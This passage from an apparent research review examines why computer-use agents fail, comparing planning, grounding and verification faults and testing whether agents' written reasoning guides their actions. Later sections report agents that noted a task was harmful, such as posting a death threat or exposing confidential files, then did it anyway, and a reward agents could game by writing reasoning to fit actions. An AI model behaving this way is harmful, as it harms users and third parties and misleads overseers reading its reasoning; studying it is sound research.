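| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | None | 24% fewer |

The increase from three successful tasks to nine on OSWorld 2.0 is weak evidence for better memory. The harness had direct shell access and maximum reasoning, while the baseline worked through the screen with the model's reasoning mode switched off. The two sets of runs also used different models to play the user and judge open-ended results. Any of these differences could have produced the six additional successes.

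The breakdown by challenge supports the same conclusion. Qwen's largest gain, from zero to 50%, was on the six tasks with moving screen elements. Scripts may let an agent avoid a moving pop-up, but a better record of the task does not stop the pop-up from moving. On tasks that require inferring unstated facts, the partial score rose by 12.5 points, slightly less than the 13.7 points for the whole benchmark. *LongHorizon-Harness* does not report separate results for tracking many items, resolving conflicts or handling new information, the challenges where an external record should help most.

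The evidence for the Opus 4.7 result is weaker than it looks. In the per-task scores, the harness completed eight tasks that the baseline did not, but it failed three that the baseline had completed. If the harness made no difference and each of those 11 changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The 34 tasks include neither the reimbursement claim nor the purchase order.

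WeaveBench provides better evidence. The harness and the baseline used the same model and the same coding agent, Claude Code, and both could use the screen and the shell. The researchers added a tool for saving screenshots as evidence and didn't state whether the baseline also had it, but the tool is unlikely to explain a gain of 29 points. The extra computation might explain some of it. On Terminal-Bench, the harness did better than the baseline with fewer tokens, so neither added tools nor a larger token budget can explain that gain.

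The harness therefore seems to improve results by itself, though the size of the gain on desktop work is uncertain. The researchers did not remove one part at a time in any experiment, so the gain could come from the external record, the independent audits, the fresh contexts or the repeated attempts that a failed audit triggers. The audits clearly matter in some cases. But an external record can be as wrong as an internal one, and the researchers report that the auditor could confirm an outdated state when new information failed to replace old evidence.

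### What to call a lost constraint

Suppose an agent completes the purchase order using the old $1,000 limit. Several different errors could produce the same form. The agent may never have opened the message that raised the limit. It may have read the message but lost it when the software compressed the history, which would be a memory slip. It may have correctly planned to redo the hardware rows but failed to do so. Or it may have treated the manager's first message as final, in which case its world model was wrong about how the rules work.

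Researchers classify such cases differently. *OSWorld 2.0* even varies within one paper: its behaviour labels put lost constraints under "planning or goal drift", while its description of failures puts dropped instructions under missed information and lost details under forgetting. *Are We There Yet?* treats such cases as failures to maintain state, and *OS-MAP* counts them as planning faults. The reported percentage of planning failures therefore depends heavily on how a paper classifies these cases.

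Checking the agent's input helps somewhat to explain why it "forgot" something. The user's instruction is in the input at every step, so an agent that drops a condition from it still has access to that condition. The condition did not influence the action, which is at least as much a fault in choosing the action as in storing information. But a rule from a chat message may have disappeared from the input, and the recorded trajectory can show whether it had.

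Researchers could test the rest by restoring the current rule to the agent's input just before it fills in the row. If the agent then gets the row right, the missing information was probably the problem. If it still uses the old limit, missing information was not the only problem. The test is imperfect because restoring the rule at that moment also reveals that it applies to the row, which the agent was supposed to work out for itself.

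## Experiments that separate planning from execution

Restoring a lost rule to the agent's input changes only one thing the agent depends on. Researchers can test planning and execution the same way, by replacing either the planner or whatever carries out its steps, keeping the other fixed, and measuring how the success rate changes. This reveals more than reading a failed run, which can show that a click missed but not whether the agent would have finished the task if the click had landed.

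Even a clean swap doesn't divide the credit neatly. Suppose a task succeeds only if the planner finds a workable plan and the grounding model then carries it out. In this invented example, the weak planner finds a workable plan on 30% of tasks and the strong one on 60%. The weak grounding model carries out a third of workable plans, and a perfect one carries out all of them. Multiplying the two shares gives the success rates:

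| | Weak grounding | Perfect grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Weak planner | 10% | 30% |
| Strong planner | 20% | 60% |

Starting from the weak pair, a better planner adds 10 points and better grounding adds 20, but both together add 50. The remaining 20 points come from tasks that need both improvements. As a result, the better planner adds 10 points if researchers install it first and 30 if they install it after improving the grounding. Someone who tested planners only with the weak grounding model would conclude that planning hardly matters.

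Planning and grounding can also compensate for each other. A planner that knows keyboard shortcuts can avoid many small buttons, so accurate grounding helps less. In that case, the gains from improving each part separately add up to more than the gain from improving both together.

### Letting people do the clicking

The most direct test of a planner is to have a person carry out its written steps. Zheng, Gou and colleagues did this in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (2024), with an agent called SeeAct. GPT-4V described the next step in words, based on a screenshot of a live website. In the oracle-grounding condition, a person found the element described and carried out the step. In the best automatic condition, software picked out candidate elements from the page's HTML and GPT-4V chose one of them.

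The agent completed 51.1% of tasks with human grounding and about 38% with automatic grounding, so perfect clicking added about 13 points. If the agent with human grounding completed every task that it completed with automatic grounding, then it also completed about one in five of the tasks that had failed, and the other four in five failed for some reason other than clicking.

Success on about half the tasks does not strongly support either the planning hypothesis or the recitation hypothesis. GPT-4V could direct a person through many real web tasks, which is hard to explain if its plans were empty. But about half the tasks remained unfinished even when grounding was no longer a problem, although the paper's title suggests that grounding was all the model lacked.

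The human helper may also have done small amounts of planning and state tracking. If the model writes "click the date field" on a page with separate fields for departure and return, a person who understands the trip will pick the right one without noticing that the instruction was incomplete. A person will also tend to wait for a page to finish loading, or realise that a button is greyed out. The 51.1% includes any such help, so it is better read as an upper estimate of what GPT-4V's decisions alone could achieve on those tasks. In a stricter version, the helper would see only the current screen and the written step, not the overall task, and would refuse any step that fitted more than one element.

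### Swapping one model at a time

Replacing a person with another model removes the problem of human judgement and makes the test cheap to repeat. Savarese and colleagues ran all four combinations of two planners, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and two grounding models. The second benchmark, WindowsAgentArena, has 154 Windows tasks.

| Planner | Grounding model | OSWorld-Verified | WindowsAgentArena |
|---|---|---|---|
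| o3 | GTA1-7B | 53.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | GTA1-32B | 55.4% | 51.2% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-7B | 61.0% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5 | GTA1-32B | 63.4% | 50.6% |

On OSWorld-Verified, the better planner added about 8 points with either grounding model, and the larger grounding model added a little over 2 points with either planner. Unlike the gains in the invented table, these add up almost exactly. But they are too small to tell whether the effects add or multiply, so they don't show that planning and grounding contribute independently. Adding the separate gains predicts 63.3% for the best pair and multiplying them predicts 63.6%, a difference of about one task.

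On WindowsAgentArena, by contrast, changing the grounding model made more difference than changing the planner. GPT-5 completed two more tasks than o3 with the smaller grounding model and one fewer with the larger. Switching to the larger grounding model added five tasks with o3 and two with GPT-5. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that the planner generally matters more.

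The OSWorld-Verified comparison also changed more than the planner. GPT-5's instructions told it to begin with a checklist of three to seven subtasks, revise it as the work progressed, and confirm that the task was possible, while o3's instructions did not ask for a checklist. The agent also generates several possible actions at each step and has a language model choose the best one, which the planner could do too. Some of the 8 points may therefore come from better instructions or better selection.

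The small effect of the grounding model has a similar complication. Both sets of instructions told the planner to use keyboard shortcuts instead of clicks where possible, and both planners had a command that writes values directly into spreadsheet cells. A planner that uses these alternatives sends fewer difficult clicks to the grounding model, so the model's accuracy has less effect on the result. The experiment therefore measures how much better grounding helps an agent that already avoids the hardest targets.

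How much replacing a component of an agent helps depends heavily on how bad the original component was. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the OSWorld-G grounding benchmark and a family of grounding models called Jedi. GPT-4o completed about 5% of OSWorld tasks when it had to find its own targets in screenshots, and 27% when Jedi-7B found them. The gain was large because GPT-4o was bad at locating targets on the screen. The same pattern appeared in *OS-MAP* when GPT-4o worked with a specialist grounding model.

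Once grounding is reasonably good, improving it further seems to raise task completion much less. GTA1-7B is almost 11 points more accurate than Jedi-7B on ScreenSpot-Pro, but with o3 as planner, GTA1-7B completed 53.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks and Jedi-7B completed 51.0%. That 2-point gap may not come from grounding, because the GTA1-7B agent also chose among eight proposed actions at each step. Savarese and colleagues found that this selection raised its score on the original OSWorld from 43.4% to 45.2%.

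Jedi-7B scored 27.0% with GPT-4o as its planner on the original OSWorld and 51.0% with o3 on the revised version, so the 24-point difference may not come from the planner alone. GTA1-7B with o3 scored 7.9 points higher on the revised version than on the original. If Jedi-7B gained about as much from the revision, replacing the planner added roughly 16 points, twice the gain from replacing o3 with GPT-5.

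Agashe and colleagues tried three planners in Agent S2 with the same set of grounding tools. The success rates, with a limit of 50 steps per task, show where each planner helped:

| Planner | Browser, email and video | Office | Several applications | All OSWorld tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7% | 19.0% | 14.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.4% | 29.1% | 13.5% | 33.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 49.7% | 25.6% | 18.2% | 34.5% |

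Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19 points higher than GPT-4o in the browser, email and video programs, but only about 3 points higher on tasks that span several applications. If the newer models' advantage came mainly from organising long tasks better, it should have been greatest on the tasks with several applications. The better planners may have known the everyday programs better or described targets more precisely. The tasks with several applications may also have been so hard for all three agents that a better planner had little chance to help.

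Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in office programs shows a problem with the experiment's design. Agent S2's planner can send a step to a visual grounding model, to text recognition that finds the exact edges of a phrase, or to a tool that fills spreadsheet cells by program. Agashe and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used the text and spreadsheet tools almost twice as often as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in this category. Swapping the planner therefore changed which tools the agent used, even though the available set stayed fixed, so at least part of the gain attributed to the planner came from more reliable execution.

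They also varied the grounding on a subset of 65 tasks. Adding the text and spreadsheet tools to the visual model raised the number of completed tasks from 18 to 20 with a 15-step limit, and from 22 to 25 with a 50-step limit. Gains of two or three tasks are too small to show how much grounding contributed. When visual grounding models were compared, two 7-billion-parameter specialists did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much larger general model. This fits the Jedi result, since a strong planner can still be worse than a small specialist at locating a button.

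### Supplying the plan

A more radical way to isolate execution is to remove the need to plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. At each turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Because the model had the procedure and every fact it needed from the start, a bad plan could not be the cause of a wrong total.

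Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller models were almost perfect on a single turn. The mathematics of repeated steps explains part of this. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, then the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of making no mistake is:

H = ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. H is about 69 steps at 99% accuracy and about 693 at 99.9%. That improvement would barely show on a one-step test, but the model could handle tasks ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore give a false impression that progress is slowing.

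In practice, the models' accuracy also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for. One cause was the length of the input. To test for another, Sinha and colleagues varied the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more wrong answers, an effect the paper calls self-conditioning. Larger models still showed the effect, but letting a model reason before it answered largely removed it. Reasoning also let models carry out many more steps in a single turn, over 1,000 for GPT-5 and about 430 for Claude 4 Sonnet.

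This is good evidence that a language model can fail a long task even when its plan is sound. It weakens the common inference that an agent that loses its way after an hour must have been unable to plan an hour's work. Self-conditioning may also help explain why agents repeat failed clicks, and why *LongHorizon-Harness* improved results by giving each subtask to an executor with a fresh history. This experiment involved no screen, so it doesn't directly support either explanation.

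"Execution" in this experiment also differs from execution in a study of misclicks. The model has to retrieve a fact, do a sum and remember the result, which is mostly state tracking, and it never has to find or press a button. The task also has no surprises, so the initial plan never needs revising, whereas a new message can make an agent's plan wrong while it processes a purchase order. The experiment shows that flawless plans are not enough for long tasks, but it cannot show how often real agents have them.

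### Changing the interface

Agents that can use commands do not have to find small buttons, so comparing them with screen-only agents seems to be another way to measure how much clumsy execution reduces success. On *MacAgentBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed 39.2% of tasks through screen control and 73.7% in a harness with commands and written recipes for particular kinds of work.

The harness's recipes probably produced most of the 34.5-point gain, since the advantage vanished on tasks for which it had no recipe. Those tasks still allowed commands, so using commands instead of clicks cannot by itself have produced most of the gain. A recipe tells the agent which steps to take in a particular program, which is knowledge that a planner needs and may lack.

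The result therefore suggests a planning problem, although changing the interface seemed to test execution. It isn't conclusive, because the tasks with recipes may also have been the ones best suited to commands. To separate the two explanations, we need the same four-way comparison as before, with screen control and commands each tested with and without recipes on the same tasks. If recipes help the screen-controlled agent just as much, it lacked know-how. If they help only when the agent can type commands, it also had trouble carrying out steps it had been given.

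*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares screen-only agents with "skill-mediated" agents on matched tasks. Matching prevents command-line agents from gaining an advantage from easier tasks, but it doesn't show what a skill contributes. A skill can make execution easier by wrapping a long series of clicks in one command, or it can supply part of the plan by explaining which menu to use. Such comparisons need to report what the skills contain so that readers can tell whether a higher score comes from easier execution or from help with planning.

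### Runs that benchmarks wrongly failed

In most research on why agents fail, researchers read recorded runs and label what went wrong, rather than swapping components. This requires knowing which runs failed, and *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that benchmarks often get this wrong.

Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, separately reviewed the reasoning, actions and screenshots from each of 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed, without seeing any other labels.

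| Benchmark | Runs | Real failures | Agent had succeeded | Task was broken | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 47 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 18 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 18 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 16 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| All | 150 | 122 | 16 | 7 | 5 |

The verdict was wrong in 23 of the 150 runs (15.3%). In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the checker rejected the answer. An AssistantBench agent looking for a place to eat got a search engine error and then a CAPTCHA. One OSWorld task required the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information.

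With so few runs per benchmark, each benchmark's rate is rough. The overall rate is also uncertain because it depends on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that all four reviewers checked, they judged between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong. Without screenshots, one model found 8 successful runs that had been wrongly marked as failures instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

If an agent scores 60% on OSWorld and 14% of its recorded failures were really successes, as in this sample, its true score would be almost 6 points higher. That is more than twice what Savarese and colleagues gained from a larger grounding model. But Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so they cannot say how many recorded successes were wrong, and correcting those would lower the score. Such errors affect a swap experiment less than a single score, because both versions of the agent are tested with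 the same faulty tasks and checkers.

### What went wrong in the real failures

Dong and colleagues looked for the earliest fault that caused each of the 122 real failures, and sorted these faults into planning, execution and verification.

| Type | Fault | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 | 29.5% |
| Verification | Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6% |
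| Verification | Missed or incorrect check | 4 | 3.3% |
| Planning | Kept replanning without finding an alternative | 20 | 16.4% |
| Planning | Departed from the instructions | 18 | 14.8% |
| Planning | Relied on a feature that did not exist | 5 | 4.1% |
| Execution | Wrong position or control | 9 | 7.4% |
| Execution | Wrong tool input or unavailable action | 6 | 4.9% |
| Execution | Lost earlier information | 2 | 1.6% |
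| Other or ambiguous | | 14 | 11.5% |

Verification faults account for 39.3% of the failures, planning faults for 35.2% and execution faults for 13.9%. If these categories are sound, they are strong evidence against the view that computer-use agents plan well and fail mainly because they click inaccurately. The verification figure is the most surprising, because repeating an action that has no effect seems like an easy mistake to avoid.

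That category also decides the ranking. In one WorkArena run, the agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results". Those clicks may all have landed where the agent intended. But *OSWorld-Human* describes a run in which GTA1's planner correctly said to click the blue "Open" button in the code editor VS Code, and the grounding model could not find the button's coordinates. The agent repeated the step and failed after 100 steps. *OSWorld-Human* counts this as a grounding failure, but under Dong and colleagues' rules, an agent has a verification fault if its plan is workable and it does not notice that its action had no effect.

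Both labels are reasonable, because the click missed and an agent that noticed would have tried something else, such as a keyboard shortcut. If all 36 runs in the category had begun with a missed click, and Dong and colleagues had counted them as grounding failures, grounding would account for 45 of the 122 failures (36.9%), more than planning, and verification would fall to 9.8%. Presumably some but not all of the 36 began that way, but the table doesn't give the number.

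Dong and colleagues point out that software could easily detect these runs by looking for repeated actions with no change on the screen. It would have to allow for pages that are still loading. Such a detector would make the counts more consistent, but someone would still have to check whether the first click hit its target.

The categories also affect how much memory seems to matter. Dong and colleagues classify only two runs as lost information, while agents in *OSWorld 2.0* frequently lose constraints. The difference may be partly due to classification, because Dong and colleagues treat departing from the instructions as a planning fault, and this could include runs where the agent forgot a requirement. Their sample also contains none of the hour-long workflows in *OSWorld 2.0*.

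### Why the grounding shares disagree

Published estimates of how often agents fail because of grounding range from 7% to more than 75%. Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts.

| Study | Agent and tasks | Share with a grounding failure | What counts | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Early agents on OSWorld, 550 failures | More than 75% | Any inaccurate mouse click | The researchers |
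| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini on WebForge, 50 tasks | 70.0% | Right target but failed click, alongside any other causes | One language model |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini on OSWorld, 316 tasks | 27.5% | The same | One language model |
| *OSWorld-Human* | GTA1 on 39 OSWorld tasks | 23% | Right step repeated with wrong coordinates | Not stated |
| Dong and colleagues | Several agents, 122 failures | 7.4% | Wrong position or control as the earliest decisive fault | Two language models and two groups of people |

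The largest difference is that Choi and colleagues count every error in a run, while Dong and colleagues count only one. If an agent misunderstands the task and also misses two buttons, Choi and colleagues add the missed buttons to the grounding total. If the misunderstanding came first and was enough to ruin the run, Dong and colleagues record only a planning failure. Counting every error makes grounding look important even in runs that would have failed anyway, but counting one can hide a grounding problem that would have caused the failure a few steps later.

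Choosing the earliest fault is also hard, because a bad click can lead to a bad plan. In an example from Savarese and colleagues, the agent UI-TARS-1.5-7B had to search for a flight from Dublin to Vienna, but the departure field said London Stansted. After several failed attempts to change the field, the agent gave up and scrolled through the page looking for the flight. A reviewer who looked only at the end of the run would blame planning, because scrolling was a poor plan. Savarese and colleagues blame both planning and grounding errors early in the run, so even looking at the beginning doesn't isolate a single cause.

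Reviewers disagree about such cases. Dong and colleagues measured agreement between two language models on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.71 on whether a run had really failed but only 0.41 on why it had failed. Human reviewers settled the disagreements, which makes the final labels more trustworthy than either model's alone. But because agreement on causes was so low, a study that used a single model as judge, like that of Choi and colleagues, could have produced quite different shares with a different model.

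The shares also use different denominators. Choi and colleagues instructed their judge to divide grounding failures by all tasks, including the successful ones. GPT-5.4-mini completed about 18% of the OSWorld tasks, so if the judge followed the instructions, grounding failures occurred in about a third of the failed runs, not 27.5%. On WebForge the correction makes almost no difference, because the agent completed only one of the 50 tasks.

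The 23% for GTA1, by contrast, rests on very few runs. Across all of OSWorld, GTA1-7B with o3 fails a little over half the tasks. At that rate it would have failed about 21 of the 39 tasks, and 23% of those failures would be about five runs. The definition is also narrow, since a single misclick that sends the agent into the wrong menu would count only if the agent kept repeating it.

Some of the variation is real, because an agent's mix of planning and grounding failures depends on the software. Choi and colleagues used the same agent, judge and definitions for OSWorld and WebForge, and grounding failures were still far more common on WebForge. They attribute this to crowded web pages with many small targets. Necessary commands hidden in menus or behind keyboard shortcuts were a problem in 67.1% of the OSWorld tasks but only 8.0% of the WebForge tasks.

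The mix of failures also changes when researchers improve the agent. Choi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from similar tasks that had succeeded. Its success rate rose slightly, from 18.3% to 20.4%, but the share of tasks with a grounding failure rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. The researchers attribute this increase to irrelevant detail in the extra images. Alternatively, the agent may have chosen the right target more often and so had more chances to miss it.

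One of their examples shows how this could happen. The agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation. Without the screenshots, it looked in the wrong menu. With them, it chose the correct icon in the sidebar but clicked in the wrong place. Its plan had improved, but it now failed at grounding instead of at finding a hidden operation. It clicked the icon correctly when Choi and colleagues replaced the screenshots with small crops around the relevant controls, in a system that also helped it recover from errors. Across all the OSWorld tasks, that system reduced grounding failures to 22.5% and raised the success rate to 27.2%. Irrelevant detail in the screenshots was therefore probably part of the problem, though the recovery examples may also have contributed to the improvement.

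## Whether the stated plan guides the actions

An agent's written plan is evidence of planning only if it influences the agent's actions. The model might instead choose each click directly from the screenshot and write a sensible plan that has no effect on that choice.

An agent asked to archive an email might write that it will click Archive, but then click Delete. It may have tried to follow its plan and missed the button, or something other than the plan may have determined the action.

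The agent might also write that it will click Delete, but then click Archive, which is the correct action. The written plan was wrong, so it did not determine what the agent did. Perhaps the agent learned in training to archive emails on screens like this one. If so, its success is not evidence that it can plan.

Finally, the agent might write that it will click Archive and then do so, but the plan didn't cause the click if the agent would have clicked Archive whatever it had written. Researchers can't tell from a recorded run whether the plan guided the action, so they have to change the text and see whether the action changes too. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, therefore counts reasoning as faithful only if it agrees with the answer and if inserting contrary reasoning changes the model's subsequent reasoning or answer.

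### Mismatches in phone agents

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, looked for mismatches between agents' reasoning and actions in both directions. Their three benchmarks supply phone screenshots, each with the correct next action. An agent receives a screenshot and the user's request, then writes its reasoning and an action. A second model, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, receives that reasoning with the screenshot and any history, and predicts which action the reasoning implies.

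Dong, Zhou and colleagues call a step an execution gap if the agent's reasoning implied the correct action but the agent took a different one. In a reasoning gap, the agent took the correct action but its reasoning implied another. Across six models, execution gaps occurred on 2% to 22% of steps and reasoning gaps on 2% to 11%. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. They conclude that most agents can reason correctly but have trouble turning their reasoning into a precise action.

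The second model also makes mistakes. For three of the agents, the researchers compared its judgements with those of people:

| Agent | Benchmark | Execution gap | Reasoning gap | Second model's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AITZ | 3.5% | 9.4% | 22.6% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | CAGUI | 2.3% | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | AndroidControl | 8.7% | 3.4% | 11.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AITZ | 11.9% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
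| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | CAGUI | 15.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidControl | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AITZ | 10.3% | 5.1% | 16.0% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | CAGUI | 21.8% | 2.9% | 21.1% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | AndroidControl | 12.3% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

The error rate is higher than the reasoning gap in every row, and higher than the execution gap in six of the nine. It may also be an underestimate, because the comparison left out the samples, about a fifth of the total, on which the human judges disagreed or could not decide. The second model's misreadings of the reasoning can be counted as gaps, so the smaller figures in the table may be mostly measurement error.

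The large execution gaps on CAGUI, which uses Chinese-language apps, are harder to dismiss, but they may have little to do with agents ignoring their plans. The second model was trained on Chinese apps and could probably find buttons that the other agents could not, so many of these gaps may come from clicks that missed their target.

Reasoning gaps, where an agent takes the right action after writing the wrong reasoning, would be better evidence that the written plan has no effect. Dong, Zhou and colleagues attribute these gaps to shortcuts that agents learn in training, but their example is weak. An agent looking for podcasts in the New York Times app wrote that it would click the back button in the top left corner, then pressed the phone's Back key. The step counts as a reasoning gap because the recorded answer was the Back key, even though the agent was only going back in a different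 way.

The effect of model size is also unclear. The paper reports that gaps shrink as models grow, and that the largest version of UI-TARS, with 72 billion parameters, still has an execution gap above 10% on AndroidControl. But it also reports smaller gaps, of about 9%, for two 7-billion-parameter versions on the same benchmark.

### Recognising a problem and carrying on

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes desktop agents that write down a good reason not to do something and then do it. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks in which the agent should not simply do what the user asked. Some tasks involve harmful or private material, some leave out important details, and others have contradictory or impossible goals.

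Nine models showed what the paper calls blind goal-directedness on an average of 80.8% of tasks. In these cases, a language model acting as judge found that the agent intended to pursue the goal despite reasons to stop or proceed differently. The agents fully carried out those intentions on 41.3% of tasks. The researchers discarded tasks that did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these figures do not estimate how often it occurs in everyday use.

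The 80.8% also does not measure how often agents contradict their own reasoning, because in many of these runs the reasoning and the action agree. For example, one task was to copy the contents of a text file, which contained a death threat, and post them as a comment. GPT-4.1 wrote about where to click and which keyboard shortcuts to use, then wrote the code to copy the text. Its action followed its reasoning, in which it did not consider whether to post a threat.

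The paper uses "thought–action disconnect" for cases where the agent contradicts itself. In one task, the user wanted to protect confidential files by setting their permissions to 777, which lets everyone read and change them. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that this was insecure and that 700, which gives access only to the owner, would be safer. It then typed the command for 777. However, it had also written that running this command was the next step if the user still wanted 777, so it had mentioned the action but did not wait for the user's decision.

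Shayegani and colleagues distinguish this from cases where the agent gives itself a reason to continue. In one such case, Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk, then wrote that it should proceed because the user had requested it. The action followed from this reasoning, although the reasoning was poor.

The researchers do not report how often the disconnect occurred, but their review of three models sets an upper limit. GPT-4.1 recognised the problem and still pursued the goal in 9 of 90 runs, Claude Sonnet 4 in 7 and o4-mini in 11. Together, these make up 10% of the 270 runs and include cases where the agent justified continuing. In most of the blind runs, the agent never recognised the problem.

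Telling agents to pause and reflect before each step lowered the average from 80.8% to 61.4%. It also made the disconnect between their reasoning and their actions more noticeable, because they described the risks more explicitly and sometimes went ahead anyway. An instruction can therefore improve an agent's written reasoning more than its behaviour.

### Calculating the better choice and not taking it

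*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch in a game where the model chooses among several buttons by name, so it cannot misclick. Each button gives random rewards around its own average. Over 50 turns, the model has to balance using a button that has given high rewards against trying others that might give higher ones.

A standard strategy scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons the player has rarely tried. Suppose one button has averaged 5 points over many turns and has a bonus of 1, while another has averaged 4 points over two turns and has a bonus of 3. The player chooses the second button because its score is 7 and the first button's is 6.

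The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight Google model, to write out this strategy, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. In those cases, it chose that button only 21% of the time, and chose the best-scoring button among those it had already tried 58% of the time. The paper's introduction gives 64% for this greedy choice.

Correct reasoning therefore does not guarantee a matching action, even when the action is only a word. But calculating that a button has the highest score is not quite the same as deciding to press it, and the model may have treated the two as separate tasks.

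Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train the versions with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote their own reasoning, and the researchers rewarded them for the points they won. Both played better after training. In one test, the smaller model's tendency to repeat the most frequent action in its history fell from 70% to 35%. When they trained it to play without written reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model that did write reasoning, which suggests that writing out its reasoning helps the model choose actions.

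Schmied and colleagues say that training narrowed the gap between knowing and doing, but the 87% and 21% figures come from the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train. The smaller models' better scores do not by themselves show that those models followed their reasoning more closely.

### Comparing performance with ability

An agent can also fall short of its abilities without contradicting anything it wrote. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this shortfall. They test a model on the separate parts of a task, predict how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities, and compare the prediction with its actual performance:

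goal-directedness = (actual − random) ÷ (predicted − random)

"Random" is the average result of acting at random. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. The researchers first ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and record its errors. A simulation then adds errors of that size to the true heights and picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

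Suppose there are three blocks, 6, 8 and 10 cm high. The possible towers are 14, 16 and 18 cm, so random choices average 16 cm. If the simulation picks the best pair 90% of the time and the next best 10%, it predicts an average of 17.8 cm. If the model's actual towers average 17.0 cm, its score is:

(17.0 − 16) ÷ (17.8 − 16) ≈ 0.56

The model gained a little over half of the height that its measuring ability made possible. A less able model with a predicted average of 17.0 cm could build the same towers and score 1.

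Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

For computer-use agents, this approach could separate clumsiness from a failure to use available skills. If an agent misses 5% of its clicks when researchers test clicking alone, the prediction for a 30-click task will already include those misses, so the agent would lose points only for doing worse than predicted.

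The measure assumes the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. If it does not, a low score may reflect poor planning instead of unused ability. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right general approach but needed a hint that their first arrangement of blocks might not be the best. All the tasks involved stacking blocks, so the scores may not carry over to desktop work.

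*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also uses probes, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity, to test whether facts about the goal are present before and after the model reasons. Probes don't rely on what the agent writes, but the information they detect may have no effect on its actions.

### Changing the reasoning

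Agreement between an agent's reasoning and its action is weak evidence that the reasoning caused the action, and developers can train agents to produce that agreement. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) describes a reward that phone agents receive when their actions match their stated intentions. An agent could earn that reward by making its actions follow its reasoning, or by writing reasoning that fits an action it would have taken anyway.

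Plan adherence is also an imperfect measure of whether a plan guides an agent's actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) defines it as the share of a plan's still-necessary parts that an agent completes within its step limit. An agent with a long plan may score poorly because it ran out of steps, and an agent can complete every part without consulting the plan.

*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) has the clearest test of whether an agent's reasoning causes its actions. An agent managing files had to work out from its history whether a file was currently locked. The histories came in pairs, with the file locked in one and unlocked in the other. For each history, the agent acted without reasoning, with the reasoning it had written for that history, or with the reasoning it had written for the other one. The table shows in how many pairs it moved the file.

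| Reasoning | Moved the file when locked | Moved the file when unlocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 4 |
| Its own | 4 | 37 |
| Written for the other history | 39 | 4 |

The agent's actions followed the written reasoning even when the history contradicted it. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same altered the action in at most two pairs. The written reasoning therefore guided the agent's actions in this experiment. It also made the agent vulnerable to errors in that reasoning, since one wrong statement about the lock outweighed the correct record in the history.

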